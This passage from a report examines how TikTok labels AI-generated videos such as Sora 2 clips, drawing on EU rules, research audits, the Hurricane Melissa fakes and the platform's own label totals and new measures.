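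Article 50 also requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to disclose deepfakes. Metadata alone is not enough, because people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Someone who posts a deepfake on social media in a personal capacity doesn't have to disclose it unless they regularly earn money that way. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Content from before 2 August 2026 does not need to be labelled retroactively, which exempts every clip made in the Sora app.

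Article 50 does not require platforms to preserve the marks in videos that other people upload. TikTok could therefore strip the metadata without breaching that article, even if the provider that generated the video had complied fully. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI has signed the section for providers, but TikTok was not on the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, as updated on 18 November.

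## TikTok's AI labels: how they are applied and how often they appeared

A Sora clip with no logo or Content Credentials could still get an AI label on TikTok if the person posting it switched one on or TikTok recognised it as AI-generated some other way. But researchers and journalists who checked found that TikTok left most AI-generated content unlabelled.

### The rule and the routes to a label

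TikTok requires creators to label AI-generated content that shows realistic scenes or people. The rule exists because such content can confuse or mislead viewers who do not know that AI made it, according to TikTok's *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024). An earlier version of the rules (TikTok, 2024) allowed a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of the AI label.

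TikTok bans some AI videos even if they are labeled. According to its *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content*, the company prohibits AI content that could mislead viewers about real events, including fake crisis events and fake authoritative sources, and the use of a private person's likeness without permission. The videos of crying Ukrainian soldiers, which TikTok removed, probably broke these rules, so a label would not have made them acceptable.

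For content that is allowed, TikTok had four main routes to a label when Sora 2 came out.

| Route | How it works | Could it catch a Sora clip with no logo or credentials? |
|---|---|---|
| Creator disclosure | The person posting switches on the label | Yes, if that person is honest |
| TikTok's own AI tools | TikTok labels what its AI effects and editing tools produce | No, unless someone also altered the clip with one of them |
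| Content Credentials | TikTok reads the signed metadata in an uploaded file | No |
| Detection models | Software estimates from the content whether AI made it | Possibly |

More than 37 million creators used TikTok's AI labelling tool between autumn 2023 and May 2024. Some people labelled their videos as AI-generated even after hiding the Sora logo, as the uploader of the food stamp video probably did. But anyone who removed the logo to deceive viewers had the same reason not to add a label.

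TikTok began reading Content Credentials on 9 May 2024, and said it was the first video-sharing platform to do so. It warned that automatic labels might increase slowly at first, because the method worked only on files that still had this metadata.

If a clip had lost both of OpenAI's marks, TikTok could identify it automatically only with its detection models. TikTok does not appear to have published how often these models miss AI videos or wrongly flag real ones. The company also relies on user reports, keyword searches and alerts from fact-checkers. Once it has identified a misleading video, it tries to find similar versions, which could work well against copies of a viral Sora clip.

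### Labels before Sora 2

The research group AI Forensics measured how often labels appeared in the weeks before Sora 2 came out by monitoring 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-generated content (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025). To find these accounts, the researchers opened a new TikTok account, watched AI posts to the end and skipped the others, so that TikTok recommended more and more AI posts. They visited each account daily from 13 August to 13 September 2025. The accounts had uploaded 43,798 posts in total, 9,898 of them during that month.

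The label counts cover 25,150 posts, apparently those from accounts that posted only AI content.

| What the post had | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No label and no mention of AI in the caption | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| AI label from the creator | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Only a mention in the caption, such as #ai | 2,946 | 11.7% |
| AI label from TikTok | 347 | 1.38% |
| Internal mark that the post was not AI-generated | 293 | 1.2% |

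The 1.38% slightly understates TikTok's labelling, because TikTok had little reason to label posts that creators had already labelled. Excluding those posts raises TikTok's share to about 2%, which is still very low. Stanusch and colleagues also estimate that TikTok's detection was 95% accurate, but this is hard to reconcile with their own counts, in which TikTok's system labelled only slightly more AI posts than it marked "not AI".

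Only 38 creators always disclosed their use of AI in some form, 112 never did, and 229 did so for some posts. Most were probably not trying hard to hide it, since 85% of the accounts that mentioned AI in captions did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers could see it without opening the full text. There was also no relevant correlation between a post's label and its reach. If labels did not reduce views, many creators may have skipped them because TikTok rarely enforced the rule.

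Viewers may have paid some attention to the labels. People were more likely to discuss AI in the comments when the creator had disclosed its use, either with the label or in the caption. The correlation was weaker for TikTok's own label, which read "Contains AI-generated media". These correlations don't show that disclosure prompted the discussion, since creators may have been more willing to disclose AI use when they expected viewers to notice it anyway.

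These figures are a baseline for Sora 2, because the monitoring ended 17 days before its release. They show that TikTok was already leaving nearly all of the labelling to creators. They don't measure what share of all AI videos on TikTok had a label, because the accounts were mass producers that the researchers found through one personalised feed operated from Italy. Somebody who posts a single Sora clip for fun may behave differently.

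### Hurricane Melissa

In late October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, AFP found dozens of AI-generated videos about the storm, most with a Sora logo (McCarthy, *AI-generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*). The videos spread mainly on TikTok. Some showed fake newscasts, severe flooding or sharks in the water. Others showed supposed locals partying or jet skiing as if the storm were harmless.

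Only some of the TikTok videos had an AI label. Many commenters seemed to believe the videos were real, despite the logo. Under a video of an old man who refused to "move for a little breeze", one person prayed for "grandpa's home and mango tree", and another asked the man to post updates about his property. Viewers also prayed for a woman who appeared to be holding babies in a house without a roof.

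The videos competed for attention with safety information about a Category 5 storm. Jamaica's information minister, Dana Morris Dixon, said many of the videos in her WhatsApp groups were fake and urged people to follow official channels. Amy McGovern, a meteorologist at the University of Oklahoma, told AFP that such videos could make people take the government's warnings less seriously and would eventually lead to deaths. AFP did not report that the videos had harmed anyone.

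After AFP flagged the videos, TikTok appeared to quickly remove more than two dozen of them, along with several accounts devoted to sharing them. AFP could see only what TikTok had not already removed, so its findings don't show how many similar videos TikTok caught on its own.

The missing labels are still hard to excuse, because most of these clips showed OpenAI's logo. Software could have detected it even if the files had no credentials, but TikTok's descriptions of its labelling methods do not mention checking for logos. Clips without the logo would have been harder to identify.

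### Indicator's two audits

AFP searched for fakes already circulating. Indicator instead posted AI content itself, so it knew every item should have had a label.

For its first audit, published on 23 October 2025, Indicator shared 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled the content made with its own AI tool but none of the other AI videos.

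This fits The Washington Post's test from the same month, in which TikTok put no label on a Sora video whose original file had valid Content Credentials. According to its own announcements, TikTok had been reading these credentials for 17 months by then. TikTok, Meta and Pinterest did not dispute Indicator's findings and described AI labelling as a work in progress.

Indicator published a second audit on 18 March 2026. It made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. TikTok labelled about one third, compared with 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest and roughly half on YouTube. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

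TikTok's labelling of content made with other companies' AI tools probably improved between the two audits. It labelled none of this content in the first audit and about a third in the second, which included none of TikTok's own tools. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the audits used different mixes of tools.

Some of the failures began before the upload. According to Indicator, Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to content made on meta.ai. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta used a different kind of metadata, and that TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube failed to recognise some images that Instagram recognised. A platform that reads only Content Credentials would miss files with Meta's metadata.

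OpenAI's files are a fairer test of TikTok, because three other platforms recognised all of them. IPTC does not list TikTok among those platforms, which suggests that TikTok missed at least some.

The audits tested whether platforms label content from well-known tools, which should be easy to label. Indicator also found that whether content was labeled depended partly on the device used to upload it, even when the tool and platform were the same. TikTok probably labeled less than a third of Sora clips that had passed through a watermark removal site, but nobody seems to have tested this.

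### What TikTok's totals leave out

On 19 November 2025, TikTok said in *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* that its efforts had helped label over 1.3 billion videos. By July 2026, TikTok's own total was over 3 billion, according to ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026). In November 2026, a TikTok executive put it at more than 5 billion since 2023 (Phelippeaux, *TikTok dévoile deux nouveaux outils de détection d’IA générative*, 2026).

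These totals count labels, so calculating the share of AI videos that TikTok caught would also require the number of unlabeled AI videos, which TikTok has not published and may not know.

TikTok's total of 1.3 billion labels does not show what share of AI videos were labelled. If the share was 45%, roughly in line with AI Forensics' figure of 55% unlabelled, TikTok would have had about 2.9 billion AI videos, 1.6 billion of them without a label. If it was 10%, TikTok would have had 13 billion AI videos.

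The 2.9 billion figure is only an illustration, because AI Forensics sampled a few hundred prolific accounts in a single feed, while TikTok's total covers everyone who posted AI content over about two years. The 45% also includes captions that mentioned AI, which TikTok might not count as labels. Counting only the official labels lowers the share to about 32% and raises the figure to 4.1 billion. Some of TikTok's labels may also be on real videos, since detection models make mistakes.

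The totals also combine labels that creators switch on, those that TikTok's tools add automatically and those that a detection model applies to undisclosed AI videos. In AI Forensics' sample, creators had added 96% of the official labels. If the same was true across TikTok, most of the billions of labels came from creators who voluntarily disclosed their AI videos.

TikTok added about 1.7 billion AI labels in the eight months to July 2026 and 2 billion in the next four months, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. TikTok may have become better at finding AI videos, or people may have posted far more of them. TikTok could separate the two explanations by checking a random sample of its videos and publishing how many AI videos in it had no label.

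### Measures from November 2025 to November 2026

TikTok announced several new measures after Sora 2 came out, but most would have done little about a Sora clip that had already lost its logo and credentials.

TikTok announced an invisible watermark in November 2025. The company said that labels may disappear when people edit a video elsewhere or upload it again, and that a watermark only TikTok could read would be harder to remove. It planned to add the watermark to content made with its own tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to uploads with Content Credentials.

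TikTok's own watermark could help identify some Sora clips. If someone uploads an original Sora file with valid credentials, TikTok can read them and add its watermark. If another user saves the clip, trims it and reposts it on TikTok, TikTok may still recognise it, although the credentials are gone. But TikTok has no reason to add the watermark if the first upload lacks credentials. Only TikTok can read the watermark, so it does not help X or a fact-checker.

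TikTok also announced a test of a control that lets people choose how much AI-generated content they see. The control is part of the "Manage topics" setting, which already covered subjects such as dance and sports. TikTok said it was meant to tailor people's feeds and would not remove AI content entirely. A control like this can reduce only the AI videos that TikTok has recognised, so it would probably not affect a realistic Sora clip that the detection models had missed.

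TikTok announced on 10 July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). TikTok said it wanted to help drive adoption of Content Credentials across the industry, and C2PA (2026) added that TikTok would help guide the standard's technical development. If more tools and platforms preserve credentials, fewer clips will arrive at TikTok without them. But a committee seat is weak evidence that a company follows the standard well, since Meta had one when Indicator found no Content Credentials on its AI images and videos.

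In the same announcement, TikTok said it would test better ways to detect accounts devoted to AI-generated spam about politics and current events, financial advice or medicine. This might do more about unmarked clips than the committee seat, because an account that posts dozens of near-identical videos of weeping soldiers is suspicious even if none of the videos has a logo. TikTok did not explain which signals the system would use, and it does not appear to have published any results.

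In November 2026 TikTok opened a public checker. *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that anyone can upload an image or video to it, even without a TikTok account. According to Phelippeaux, the checker looks for the invisible watermark and for what TikTok calls a "transparency signal", but it recognises only content made or edited with TikTok's own AI features. It therefore cannot identify an ordinary Sora clip, and users who don't know this might take a negative result as evidence that the clip is real.

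At the same event, TikTok presented one other tool that does not depend on marks from the company whose AI made the video. It searches for videos that resemble a particular creator or public figure and lists them on a dashboard, where that person can report AI-generated ones. It might have found the clips that used the faces of Aleksei Gubanov and Vladimir Ivanov if they had been enrolled. In November 2026 only a handful of creators had access, and TikTok planned to give it to more over the following months. The tool would not have helped with the old man in the hurricane video unless he resembled someone enrolled in it.
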